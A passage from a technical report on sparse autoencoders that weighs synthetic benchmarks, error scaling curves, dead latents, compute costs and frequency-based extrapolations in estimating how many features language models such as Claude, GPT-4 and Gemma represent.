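A size sweep also requires a choice of sparsity, and the right choice depends on K, the number of features active at once. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, looked for a way to measure K. Counting the nonzero entries of the code overestimated it. Dividing the average sum of the entries by the average largest entry worked better. This measure counts features in proportion to their strength, so it would be 2 if every vector had three features with strengths 1, ½ and ½. A second measure added a penalty for whatever the reconstruction missed.

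On artificial vectors with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, both measures followed the true value up to about 20 and then levelled off. They worked almost as well when the dictionary had four times as many latents as features. This makes them useful when M is unknown, but it also means they cannot be used to find M.

Deng and colleagues also applied the measures to data with no sparse features, such as normally distributed random noise, and the measures clearly distinguished it from sparse data. The word-piece vectors of several small language models, and every layer of four versions of the language model BERT, were sparser than such noise by these measures. This supports the linear representation hypothesis with few active features. The researchers warned, however, that the test may fail when M is much larger than d, because sums of so many possible directions start to resemble noise. Their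 artificial data had at most eight features per dimension. A few thousand common features could also make a layer look sparse while millions of rare ones remained undetected.

An SAE with the wrong L0 can learn the wrong directions even if its dictionary is the right size. Suppose feature A is present in every input and feature B in half of them, both at strength 1 and at right angles to each other. Suppose also that the SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. If its latents are A and B, it misses one feature on half the inputs. If they are A and a direction halfway between A and B, it reconstructs every input exactly, so training favors the blend over B.

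The SAE can also learn wrong directions if A and B never occur together and it must use two latents on every input. One latent could be tilted ten degrees away from A and the other ten degrees away from B, so that the angle between them is 110 degrees. Together they can reproduce either feature exactly, so the reconstruction error is the same as with the true directions. A penalty on activity would favor the true directions, but a TopK SAE has no such penalty. In both examples, the SAE has the right number of live latents and perfect reconstruction, but at least one wrong direction.

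### Harder artificial tests

The 2022 data lacked much of the structure of language. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) adds some of it to 16,384 features planted in 768 dimensions. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can appear only when "dog" and "animal" do. Features directly under the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird" under "animal", exclude one another. Other features tend to occur together. Base prevalence ranges from 0.05 percent for the rarest feature to 40 percent for the most common, and 34 features are active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features' directions overlap about as much as those of a billion features would in a real model with 2 billion parameters.

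They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they assumed that real SAEs are also too small. None recovered the features perfectly, even though every vector was an exact sum of planted directions. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the vector on their own, matched the planted features best but reconstructed the vectors poorly. SAEs that choose their latents one at a time reconstructed the vectors well by using chance overlaps between directions, without learning the features. This is another reason for caution about the result on Qwen3-4B, where a one-at-a-time encoder preserved the model's predictions better than a standard one.

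Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 from 15 to 45 and found a trade-off between precision and recall. Precision is the share of a latent's activations on which its feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent activates. These SAEs have dictionaries too small to include latents for some of the 34 active features, so the true L0 of 34 is not the right target for them. The best L0 therefore changes with dictionary size, and a sweep over one has to include the other.

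Another study using the same data, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the first 4,096 features, which are generally the most common. If so, dictionaries that are much too small could still agree closely with larger ones, which is the weakness in the 2022 agreement signal.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more severe test with far fewer dimensions. The researchers trained SAEs on data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and set both the dictionary size and L0 to the true values. Three types of SAE still recovered almost none of the features, though they explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all the features in one of two versions of the data.

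The table compares the three experiments by the number of dimensions that compressed sensing calls for, K log(M/K), leaving out its constant factor.

| Features (M) | Dimensions (d) | Active on average (K) | K log(M/K) divided by d | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.09 | Nearly complete |
| 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.27 | Imperfect for all five types, with 4,096 latents |
| 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 1.0 | Almost none for three types, nearly complete for TopK in one version |

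The early success came in by far the easiest of these settings. In the hardest, the vectors may barely contain enough information to identify the active features. But the success of the TopK SAE shows that the directions could be learned in at least one version, so crowding alone does not explain why the others failed there. The explained variance is close to the minimum of 65 percent that Templeton and colleagues reported for their Claude dictionaries. They had other evidence for their latents, including what the latents responded to, but reconstruction at that level does not by itself show that an SAE has found the right features.

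### When a size sweep can find the true number

In the 2022 experiment, the total was visible because the list of features ended abruptly at the 512th. The average feature was present in about 1 percent of inputs, so most features appeared many times in the SAEs' training data. Even in SynthSAEBench, a feature with the lowest base prevalence would occur about 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples.

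Real features probably have no such cutoff. A feature for one street corner in San Francisco might occur a handful of times in a billion tokens. If there are always rarer features to find, a larger dictionary trained on more text can keep finding them. A sweep would then measure how many features are common enough to learn from a given amount of text, which depends on the SAE's training as well as on the language model.

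Dead latents are therefore a poor guide to the total number of features. In 2022, their absence suggested that a tiny model had over 100,000 features. By the same reasoning, the 65 percent of latents that were dead in the largest Claude dictionary would imply that it had more latents than the much larger model has features. That estimate would be too low, because the dictionary had no latents for many things that Claude demonstrably knew. Its latents could have died because training gave them too few examples of rare features, or because the training itself worked badly.

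The other conditions are also doubtful in real models. In the artificial data, each vector was an exact sum of features with fixed directions, and the experimenters could adjust the sparsity until the planted directions appeared. In a language model, specific features depend on general ones, many features occur together, and nobody knows the true K. Some features may also need several dimensions, like the circles and spheres planted in later simulations. A sweep can still show that larger dictionaries find more directions that recur across training runs, but the dictionary size at which that number appears to level off measures M only if these conditions hold.

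## What larger dictionaries show about the total

Conjecture's largest dictionary in 2022 had 102,400 latents. By 2024, Anthropic had trained one more than 300 times as large for Claude 3 Sonnet. Larger dictionaries reproduce activations more accurately, and researchers have fitted formulas to how the error falls as N grows. If a dictionary of a certain size captured all of a layer's features, we might expect the error to stop falling at that size. So the curve seems to offer a way to estimate M without knowing the features in advance.

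### From thousands of latents to millions

For *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Their largest GPT-4 dictionary had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its model's dimension, so an exact ratio of latents to dimensions can be calculated only for open models.

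Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe SAEs for every layer of two of Google DeepMind's open Gemma 2 models. AlphaNeural's *gemma scope*, a copy of the release's model card, lists sizes from 16,384 to about 1 million latents. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, covered all 32 layers of Meta's open Llama-3.1-8B with dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a second collection, for the Gemma 3 models, in December. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, list its dictionaries, which have up to about 1 million latents. In October 2026, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) added dictionaries of up to 524,288 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

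The table gives live latents where the researchers used the same 10-million-token test as for Claude.

| Model | Dimensions (d) | Latents (N) | Live latents | Latents per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 2,048 to about 2 million | about 0.2 million of 2 million in the worst case | 2.7 to 2,700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32,768 and 131,072 | – | 8 and 32 |
| Gemma 2 2B (2024) | 2,304 | 16,384 to 1 million | – | 7 to 455 |
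| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 3,584 | 16,384 to 1 million | – | 4.6 to 293 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | not public | 1 million | 1 million | unknown |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | not public | 4.2 million | 2.7 million | unknown |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | not public | 34 million | 12 million | unknown |
| GPT-4 | not public | 16 million | 15 million | unknown |
| Gemma 3 270M (2025) | 640 | 16,000 to 1 million | – | 25 to 1,600 |
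| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 5,376 | 16,000 to 1 million | – | 3 to 190 |
| Gemma 2 2B (2026) | 2,304 | 16,384 to 524,288 | – | 7 to 228 |

The ratios in the last column depend more on the researchers' budgets than on the models. McDougall and colleagues used the same maximum dictionary size for a model with 270 million parameters as for one with 27 billion. The smaller model therefore gets about eight times as many latents per dimension, but this isn't evidence that it has eight times as many features per dimension. The largest dictionaries are also not always the most useful. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the versions with 262,000 latents for most people who want to find features connected to a model's behaviour.

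Only rough estimates are possible for Claude and GPT-4. Even if Claude 3 Sonnet had 20,000 dimensions, 12 million live latents would be 600 per dimension.

However, many live latents may not correspond to features. Gao and colleagues thought that a large fraction of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. In their GPT-2 dictionaries, they often found pairs of very active latents that pointed in almost opposite directions. The less active latent in each pair never seemed to mean anything, and they suspected that it only cancelled false activations of the other. Such a pair counts as two live latents but represents at most one feature.

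The training text also limits what a dictionary can find. Gao and colleagues fed GPT-4 passages of only 64 tokens and acknowledged that this might be too short for the model's most interesting behaviour. A feature that appears only after several pages of text could not have entered the dictionary, however large the dictionary was. Templeton and colleagues left the dialogue format Claude uses with its users out of their training text, although some of their latents still responded to it.

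### How the error falls

In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team published a study of how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger dictionary and longer training. The computing power needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. The team trained many SAEs on one layer of a small four-layer model and looked for the combination of latents and steps that gave the lowest loss for each amount of computing power. The loss was the squared error plus five times the penalty on activity.

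Templeton and colleagues repeated the analysis for Claude 3 Sonnet. The lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power of the computing budget, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. These trends helped them plan their largest dictionary, but are less useful for estimating M, because the best dictionary for a given budget would usually still improve with more training.

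Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries until they stopped improving. They held the number of active latents, k, fixed in each comparison because the error depends strongly on it. Anthropic's team found the same dependence in its small models. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents on the four-layer model's residual stream, the FVU was 0.10 when about 82 latents were active on average and 0.25 when about 9 were.

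For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error as a function of both N and k:

$$L(N,k) = \exp(-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln N - 0.042\ln k\,\ln N) + \exp(-1.32 - 0.085\ln k)$$

Here L is the FVU. The formula is easier to read at a single value of k. With 32 active latents, it becomes

$$L(N) \approx 1.49\,N^{-0.163} + 0.20$$

Only the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The formula gives an error of 0.42 at 131,072 latents, 0.36 at 1 million and 0.30 at 16 million. At 16 million latents, the second term, which is constant, makes up two-thirds of the error. Gao and colleagues ran out of computing power before they could train the actual dictionary of that size to this level, so they left it out of the series.

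The formula fitted the measurements much better with a constant than without one, which was surprising. In principle an SAE needs no constant, because a large enough dictionary could have a latent pointing at every possible activation vector. Such an SAE would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, though studying its latents would teach us nothing about the model's features.

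They tentatively suggest that activations contain parts with different amounts of structure, possibly including some noise. They tested how SAEs handle noise by training them on random vectors with 768 entries, the same number as in GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell as N to the power of −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small. At these rates, halving the error would take a dictionary about 14 times larger for GPT-2 small's activations and about 33 million times larger for the noise. Error that shrinks this slowly is hard to tell from a constant over any range of sizes that researchers can test. So the 0.20 may include error that would eventually disappear, but only with dictionaries too large for anyone to build.

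A lower error also doesn't prove that a dictionary has found more features. Gao and colleagues point out that a larger dictionary offers more combinations of latents, so it can match each vector more closely whatever its latents represent. Similarly, He and colleagues raise the possibility that the extra latents stand for frequent combinations of features that a smaller dictionary already had. They found at least one counterexample, a latent for Brexit in their larger dictionary. The most similar latent in the smaller one responded to historical movements in general.

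### What the remaining error costs GPT-4

An FVU is hard to interpret because some parts of an activation vector affect the model's output more than others. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-4's activations with the 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstructions and measured how well the model predicted text. Its predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power.

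The same dictionary scores a nearly perfect 98.2 percent on an older measure, which compares the harm to the model's predictions from using the reconstruction with the harm from replacing the activations with zeros. Gao and colleagues consider the score misleading because zeros harm the predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

Neither percentage measures the share of features a dictionary has found. A dictionary could lack a billion features and score about the same if each of them appeared only once in 10 billion tokens. The loss in quality could also come from errors in the strengths of features the dictionary has found. The 10 percent figure does show that what the dictionary misses affects the model's output, so it cannot all be noise that later layers ignore.

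At the same k, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. This could be because larger models represent more features overall, or because they represent more at once, which would force an SAE limited to 32 active latents to leave more of them out. Tokens late in a passage are also harder to reconstruct than early ones, and Gao and colleagues suggest this may be because more features are present by then.

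### Why the curve cannot give the total

A simple model shows what the error curve would look like if dictionaries found features in order of frequency. The derivation is this report's own, although Templeton and colleagues speculated about a similar pattern. They mention Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one.

Number the features from the most common to the rarest, and suppose that feature i has prevalence

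$$p_i = C\,i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

where C and α are positive constants. A value of α near zero comes close to Zipf's law. Suppose also that every feature has strength 1 when it is present, that the errors from missing different features simply add up, and that a dictionary with N latents reproduces the N most common features exactly and misses the rest. A missed feature then adds its prevalence to the average squared error. If the list of features never ends, the total error from missed features is approximately

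$$\sum_{i>N} C\,i^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{C}{\alpha}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

If a stands for C/α and c for any error that adding latents does not remove, the loss is c + aN^(−α), which has the same form as the formula fitted for GPT-4 at a fixed k. With k = 32, the fit implies α is about 0.163, so the feature ranked 10 millionth would be about 15 times rarer than the one ranked millionth.

Now let the list end at feature M. The sum stops there, so the part of it beyond M drops out:

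$$L(N) = c + a\left(N^{-\alpha} - M^{-\alpha}\right) = \left(c - aM^{-\alpha}\right) + aN^{-\alpha}$$

This is the same curve as before with a different constant. Fitting a formula to measured errors gives a value for the whole bracket, c − aM^(−α), which many combinations of c and M can produce. For GPT-4 at k = 32, the bracket is 0.20, and the following combinations fit equally well.

| Total number of features (M) | Error that extra latents never remove (c) |
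|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.27 |
| 1 billion | 0.25 |
| 1 trillion | 0.22 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 |

All four predict the same error for every dictionary with up to 100 million latents. The largest GPT-4 dictionary has 16 million, so measurements on it and smaller dictionaries cannot distinguish between the four.

A limited number of features makes the fitted constant smaller, because a dictionary has less left to miss. If the activations consisted only of features that a dictionary could find, c would be zero and the fitted constant would be negative. Gao and colleagues found a positive constant, so within this model some error must have another source, such as noise or the limit of 32 active latents. The flattening of the curve is not evidence that GPT-4's features are running out.

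Measuring c separately would in theory solve the problem, but the estimate of M would be extremely sensitive to errors in c. If c were known to be between 0.24 and 0.26, M could be anywhere from about 350 million to 4 billion. Uncertainty in the fitted exponent would widen that range.

The other way to find M would be to build a dictionary larger than M and see the error stop falling. In the model, the error curve has a sharp corner at N = M. A real SAE might not show one, because extra latents could split features into narrower pieces or fit noise, and either would keep lowering the error slightly.

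The model is also too simple. If α depended only on the features, it would not change with k, the number of latents an SAE may use at once. But the fitted exponent changes from −0.163 at k = 32 to −0.221 at k = 128, so it partly reflects the SAE's settings. The assumption that dictionaries find more common features first is doubtful too. Templeton and colleagues did find that larger dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts, but a feature's contribution to the error depends on its strength as well as its frequency. A rare feature that is very strong when present could therefore get a latent before a common but weak one.

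The frequencies of actual latents don't follow the model's pattern either. If the nth latent had a frequency proportional to n^(−1.163), there would be more latents at each lower level of frequency, down to the rarest. Gao and colleagues instead found that the logarithms of the frequencies roughly follow a bell curve, with most latents in the middle and fewer at the rare end. Either the features themselves have this distribution, or SAEs divide them up in a way that changes their distribution. In both cases, extrapolating a power law from millions of latents to billions of features is risky.

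### What dead latents mean

The error curve does not show how many features there are, but the share of dead latents might. That share rose from 2 to 65 percent as the Claude dictionaries grew, as we would expect if the larger dictionaries had more latents than there were features to find.

The same dictionaries contradict this explanation. The one with 4 million latents had about 2.7 million live ones, while the one with 34 million had about 12 million. More than a third of the latents in the 4-million-latent dictionary were dead, even though the larger dictionary used at least 9 million more. These additional live latents may be narrower pieces of features that the 4-million-latent dictionary already had, so they don't show that M is at least 12 million, but they show that latents can die long before an SAE runs out of ways to use them.

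The sparsity penalty can turn a latent off before it has learned anything. In February 2024, Anthropic's team studied a group of latents from an earlier experiment that fired extremely rarely. A replication by Neel Nanda had found that the encoder weights of these latents all pointed in nearly the same direction, while their decoder directions looked random. The team hypothesized that these latents had never found a useful direction. Whenever such a latent fires, it tends to make the reconstruction worse, so training pushes its weights down. It then fires less often and has fewer chances to learn.

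A latent with no feature left to represent could also have a random decoder direction, so random directions are not decisive. Testing whether changes in training make dead latents useful again is more informative. Gao and colleagues made two such changes. They started each latent with an encoder direction equal to its decoder direction, so that it would at first respond to vectors it could help reconstruct. They also added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which at each step trains the 512 or so dead latents with the largest values to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. AuxK increases training compute by only about 10 percent.

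Without these changes, up to 90 percent of the latents died in tests on a GPT-2 dictionary of about 2 million. With AuxK, almost all were alive at the end of training. In the 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary, only 7 percent were dead. Reconstructions were also substantially worse when many latents died, so the latents these changes kept alive must have been reducing the error, and most of the deaths in these dictionaries were failures of training.

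Anthropic's team had similar success with other methods. By April 2024, it had changed the sparsity penalty and the starting weights and was increasing the penalty gradually during the first 5 percent of training. Less than 1 percent of latents died, and the loss kept falling as dictionaries grew to several million latents, across models of different sizes. But the team's Claude dictionaries, published a month later, had many more dead latents, plausibly because they were trained too little. Templeton and colleagues chose the number of training steps for the largest dictionary to get the lowest loss from a fixed budget, which does not require every latent to be active. They expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents.

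A low number of dead latents is equally weak evidence that many features remain to be found. AuxK trains dead latents on the leftover error, whatever it consists of. If that error were mostly noise, the latents could stay active by fitting it.

Different studies also use different tests for dead latents. He and colleagues counted a latent as inactive if it did not fire in 100,000 tokens, and considered about 10 percent inactive latents satisfactory. They attributed these partly to extremely rare features and partly to failures of training. A latent that fires on average once in a million tokens has a 90 percent chance of being counted as inactive by their test, but almost no chance of not firing in the 10 million tokens used for Claude and GPT-4. Many latents inactive by the shorter test could therefore represent real but rare features.

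### The cost of a complete dictionary

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of the total number of features, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude had. They gave no calculation of the computing power needed, but the main reasons it would be so high are easy to reconstruct.

An SAE has an encoder weight and a decoder weight for every combination of a latent and a dimension. For a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary with a billion latents would need about 8 trillion weights, a thousand times as many as the language model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so training the SAE would take about a thousand times as much compute as training the model on the same text.

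An SAE may need less text than a language model, but it needs enough to include rare features. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if an SAE needs a certain number of examples of each feature to learn it, the amount of text has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Suppose the rarest of a billion features occurs once in a billion tokens, and an SAE needs 1,000 examples of it. Training the SAE would then take a trillion tokens. If the language model was trained on 10 trillion, training the SAE for this one layer would take about 100 times as much compute as training the model.

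More efficient programs help only somewhat. Gao and colleagues skipped calculations for inactive latents, which can reduce training compute by up to a factor of six. The encoder still has to compute a value for every latent to determine which are active. Even with the full sixfold reduction, training dictionaries for all 32 layers of the model in this example would take more than 500 times as much compute as training the model.

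Researchers have increased the number of latents much faster than the amount of training text. The Gemma 2 dictionaries with 16,384 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, and those with about 1 million latents were trained on 16 billion. The number of training tokens per latent fell from about 244,000 to about 15,000. For the GPT-4 dictionary, it was about 2,400.

Gao and colleagues found that the amount of text an SAE needed before it stopped improving grew more slowly than the number of latents, N, at approximately N^0.65 for GPT-4. They noted that this trend cannot continue forever, because each latent would eventually have almost no text to learn from. The trend may also make large dictionaries look more complete than they are. Very rare features contribute so little to average error that an SAE can seem to have stopped improving before it has been trained on enough examples of them.

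Training one dictionary for several layers at once could avoid learning the same feature repeatedly. But McDougall and colleagues report that its number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, because each latent can help reconstruct later layers as well as its own. When they tried to build such a dictionary by combining dictionaries for separate layers, they found that many latents on different layers represented roughly the same concept.

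Templeton and colleagues suggested two ways to train dictionaries with less computation. One is to divide a dictionary into parts and use only some of them for each token, which Gao and colleagues also favoured. The other is to learn rare features from fewer examples, perhaps by using information about how activations affect the model's output. Either might allow much larger dictionaries, but researchers could find the total number of features, M, by comparing dictionaries of different sizes only if the largest had more than M features.

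## Estimates from how often concepts occur

The features missing from the largest dictionaries tend to be rare, and researchers can estimate how rare by counting how often people write about the corresponding concepts. If how often the rarest concepts in a dictionary occur varies predictably with the dictionary's size, researchers can extrapolate to concepts that no dictionary contains.

### Which concepts have a latent

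Templeton and colleagues looked for such a pattern in their three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. They gave Claude a short phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, but one for mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, just barely did.

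This procedure can miss a latent that ranks sixth or that Claude describes badly. It can also overcount matches, because a latent for only part of a concept counts as one.

The largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, lacks latents for some concepts that Claude knows. Claude can list all of London's boroughs when asked, and can name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of 32.

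To see what determines whether a concept has a latent, the researchers listed 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names that had few other common meanings and varied widely in frequency. They then counted how often each name appeared, with a space on either side, in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The count is rough because it includes uses of "lead" unrelated to the metal and leaves out any name followed by a comma.

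Common elements almost always had a latent and rare ones did not. The share of concepts with a latent rose along an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of frequency, and the curve was similar for all four lists. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. That is slightly less than one mention per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and slightly less than one per 12 million for the largest. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries approximately coincided.

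The researchers could not tell whether a rare concept lacked a latent because the SAE was trained on too few examples of it or because Claude itself had no feature for it. The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's, so concepts that were rare in one were rare in the other. A concept that Claude never learned adds nothing to M. The boroughs are stronger evidence than the lists in this respect because the researchers confirmed that Claude had learned them.

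### A billion latents for a one-in-a-billion concept

Templeton and colleagues concluded that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens should take on the order of a billion live latents. This follows from their rule, although that many live latents would give only slightly better than even odds of including any particular concept of that frequency.

The three dictionaries cover only a 12-fold range of live latents, and the claim extrapolates by another factor of 83. Small errors in the rule make little difference to the estimate. A dictionary would need 1.6 billion live latents to include the concept if the frequency threshold fell as the 0.9th power of their number, and 670 million if it fell as the 1.1th power.

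A larger problem is that the rule applies only to live latents, which researchers can count only after training. The largest Claude dictionary had 2.8 times as many latents in total as live ones, and at that ratio a billion live latents would require a dictionary of 2.8 billion. Researchers would also need to test far more than 10 million tokens to detect a latent that fires once in a billion tokens.

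A concept whose name appears once in a billion tokens may also have a feature that is present considerably more often. If latents followed Zipf's law exactly and 300 were active on an average token, the maximum consistent with Templeton and colleagues' figures, the 12-millionth most common latent would fire about once in 675,000 tokens. That is 18 times as often as a name at the threshold appears. Part of the gap could arise because a latent fires on several tokens around each mention, or on mentions that a search for the English name misses. For example, Claude's latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fires on descriptions of the bridge in other languages, and weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

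Estimating M with this rule also requires the frequency of the rarest concepts for which the model has features. Suppose a model trains on 10 trillion tokens and forms a feature for anything mentioned at least 1,000 times. Its rarest features would then correspond to concepts mentioned once in 10 billion tokens, and by the same rule it would have about 10 billion features. The estimate would be 100 billion if 100 mentions were enough, and 100 million if 100,000 were needed. The coverage study does not measure how many mentions a model needs, so its results don't favor any of these estimates.

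### From neighbourhoods to coffee shops

Chris Olah used what Claude knows about San Francisco to estimate how many features were missing. His argument appeared in a July 2024 bulletin that Anthropic asked readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The largest dictionary, which had about 13 million live latents by his count, covered only some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about street intersections and small coffee shops. Olah presumed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggested to him that there were at least two orders of magnitude more features, and probably more.

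Multiplying 13 million by 100 places per neighbourhood gives 1.3 billion places, but the 100 is an informal guess. The number of features depends on how many of these places Claude knows, which Olah did not count. The estimate also assumes that Claude has a separate feature for each place, but it might instead identify a place by a combination of more general features.

The multiplication also assumes that San Francisco is typical. Many latents have nothing to do with places, and a latent for a closing bracket in computer code has no obvious set of a hundred more specific concepts corresponding to the places in a neighbourhood. San Francisco is also probably better documented than most cities of its size, so Claude may know fewer places in the average neighbourhood elsewhere. On the other hand, if the dictionary had latents for only half of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, there would be 200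 places for each neighbourhood with a latent, and the estimate would be 2.6 billion.

The argument is more convincing as a claim about frequency. Olah noted that the missing features would be correspondingly rare. If a typical coffee shop comes up a hundredth as often as its neighbourhood, Claude must have features at least a hundred times rarer than those for neighbourhoods. By the coverage rule, finding features that rare takes about 100 times as many live latents, which again gives 1.3 billion. This version requires Claude to have features for most things as common as the coffee shops, whatever their subject, but it doesn't require every latent to have a hundred subdivisions.

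Olah mentioned two other possible groups of rare features. Claude could identify him, but the team was a long way from finding a "Chris Olah" feature. There might also be features for memorised material, which could be very numerous and extremely rare. A list of concepts would miss these because nobody has names for them. Olah gave no numbers for either group, and he suggested that features below some frequency might be impossible to find without a breakthrough in method.

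### How quickly latent frequencies fall

A hundredfold drop in frequency corresponds to a hundredfold increase in the number of features only if frequencies follow Zipf's law. Researchers can check this by ranking a dictionary's latents by frequency, starting with the most frequent, and plotting frequency against rank on logarithmic axes. A power law appears as a straight line. In the earlier model in which dictionaries find features in order of frequency, the prevalence p_i of the ith feature is proportional to i^(−(1 + α)), so the line has a slope of −(1 + α). Under Zipf's law, α is zero and the slope is −1.

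In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the slope between the 100th and the 10,000th latent is −0.74 (16,384 latents) and −0.57 (32,768 latents). Under the definition above, these slopes make α equal to −0.26 and −0.43. Some researchers who use the same definition, and assume that each latent corresponds to one feature, have mistakenly taken the slopes to mean that α is about 0.5 to 0.7.

The sign has a large effect on any extrapolation. If the dictionary has found the 13 million most common features and the rarest features are 100 times rarer than the last one found, the total is

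$$M = 13\text{ million}\times 100^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

With the correct values of α, this gives 6.6 billion and 42 billion features. With α misread as 0.74 and 0.57, it gives about 180 million and 240 million. A shallower slope gives a larger total because frequency falls more slowly, so features that are 100 times rarer are much further down the list.

Other dictionaries have steeper slopes. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. The slopes in the middle of their rankings were between −1.00 and −1.20, with the larger dictionaries slightly shallower. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the open GPT-2 small dictionaries that OpenAI had released. He fitted a version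 of Zipf's law in which frequency is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(i+6.8)^{1.0}}$$

The 6.8 flattens the curve for the most common latents and makes almost no difference for rarer ones. Ayonrinde uses α for the whole exponent, so his α of 1.0 corresponds to an α of zero here.

The table applies the formula to each slope. Its last row uses the exponent from the GPT-4 error curve, which gives a slope only if the frequency-order model is right.

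| Where the slope comes from | Slope | α | Total, if the rarest features are 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 32,768 latents | −0.57 | −0.43 | 42 billion |
| Gemma Scope, 16,384 latents | −0.74 | −0.26 | 6.6 billion |
| GPT-2 small (Ayonrinde) | −1.0 | 0 | 1.3 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B (Peter and Søgaard) | −1.00 to −1.20 | 0 to 0.20 | 600 million to 1.3 billion |
| GPT-4 error curve, 32 active latents | −1.16 | 0.16 | 680 million |

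The totals show how much Olah's 1.3 billion would change if Claude's features had the same slope as these models' features, and they differ by a factor of 70. They are not estimates for these models.

The shallow Gemma Scope slopes are the least plausible for such a long extrapolation. When the slope is shallower than −1, rare features are so numerous that together they make up most of the features present on a typical token. Extending the line to a billion features would multiply the average number of active features by about 19 for the smaller dictionary and about 86 for the larger one. If 80 latents were active per token before the extension, about 1,500 or 6,800 features would be present at once after it. The second figure exceeds the number of dimensions in any Gemma 2 layer, and no method could separate that many features in one vector. Either the line gets steeper at lower frequencies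 or there are well under a billion features.

The Claude coverage study also supports a slope near −1. If a dictionary finds features in order of frequency, the frequency threshold above which concepts get latents should follow the same slope as the features. Between the smallest and the largest Claude dictionary, the number of live latents rose about 12-fold, and the threshold fell by about the same factor. With a slope of −0.57, it would have fallen only about fourfold, and the curves for the two dictionaries would have been a factor of three apart after rescaling. They roughly coincided. This evidence is about how often names occur in text, not how often the latents themselves are active, but it comes from dictionaries with millions of latents.

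At the rare end of the ranking, frequencies fall faster than a power law predicts. Peter and Søgaard found this in all their dictionaries. Their sample of only 100,000 tokens was probably large enough, since even the rarest latent in their smallest dictionary would fire about 38 times if Zipf's law held throughout. Ayonrinde found a similar departure beyond about the 20,000th latent. The faster fall also fits the bell-shaped distribution of frequencies that OpenAI's researchers reported, which looks nearly straight in the middle of the ranking and bends downward at the end.

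The drop could mean that there are fewer rare features than Zipf's law predicts, in which case the totals in the table are too high. Ayonrinde instead suspected that the drop came from how the SAEs were trained, because latents that rarely fire get little training. He called a latent "dying" if it was among the rarest quarter and fired less than 60 percent as often as his curve predicted. If he is right, the end of the ranking, which matters most for estimating M, reflects how SAEs learn and contains little information about the model's rare features.

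A dictionary can also distort the middle of the ranking. If it divides one common feature among ten latents, it replaces one frequent entry with ten less frequent ones, which changes the slope even though the model is the same. The difference between the two sets of Gemma dictionaries suggests that the slope depends on the type of SAE, the amount of training or the layer, as well as on the language model.

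### The effective number of features

Another use of frequencies avoids extrapolation. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, give every latent a weight according to how much it is used, and combine the weights into an "effective" number of features. They first calculate each latent's share of all the activation in the dictionary, over a large sample of inputs:

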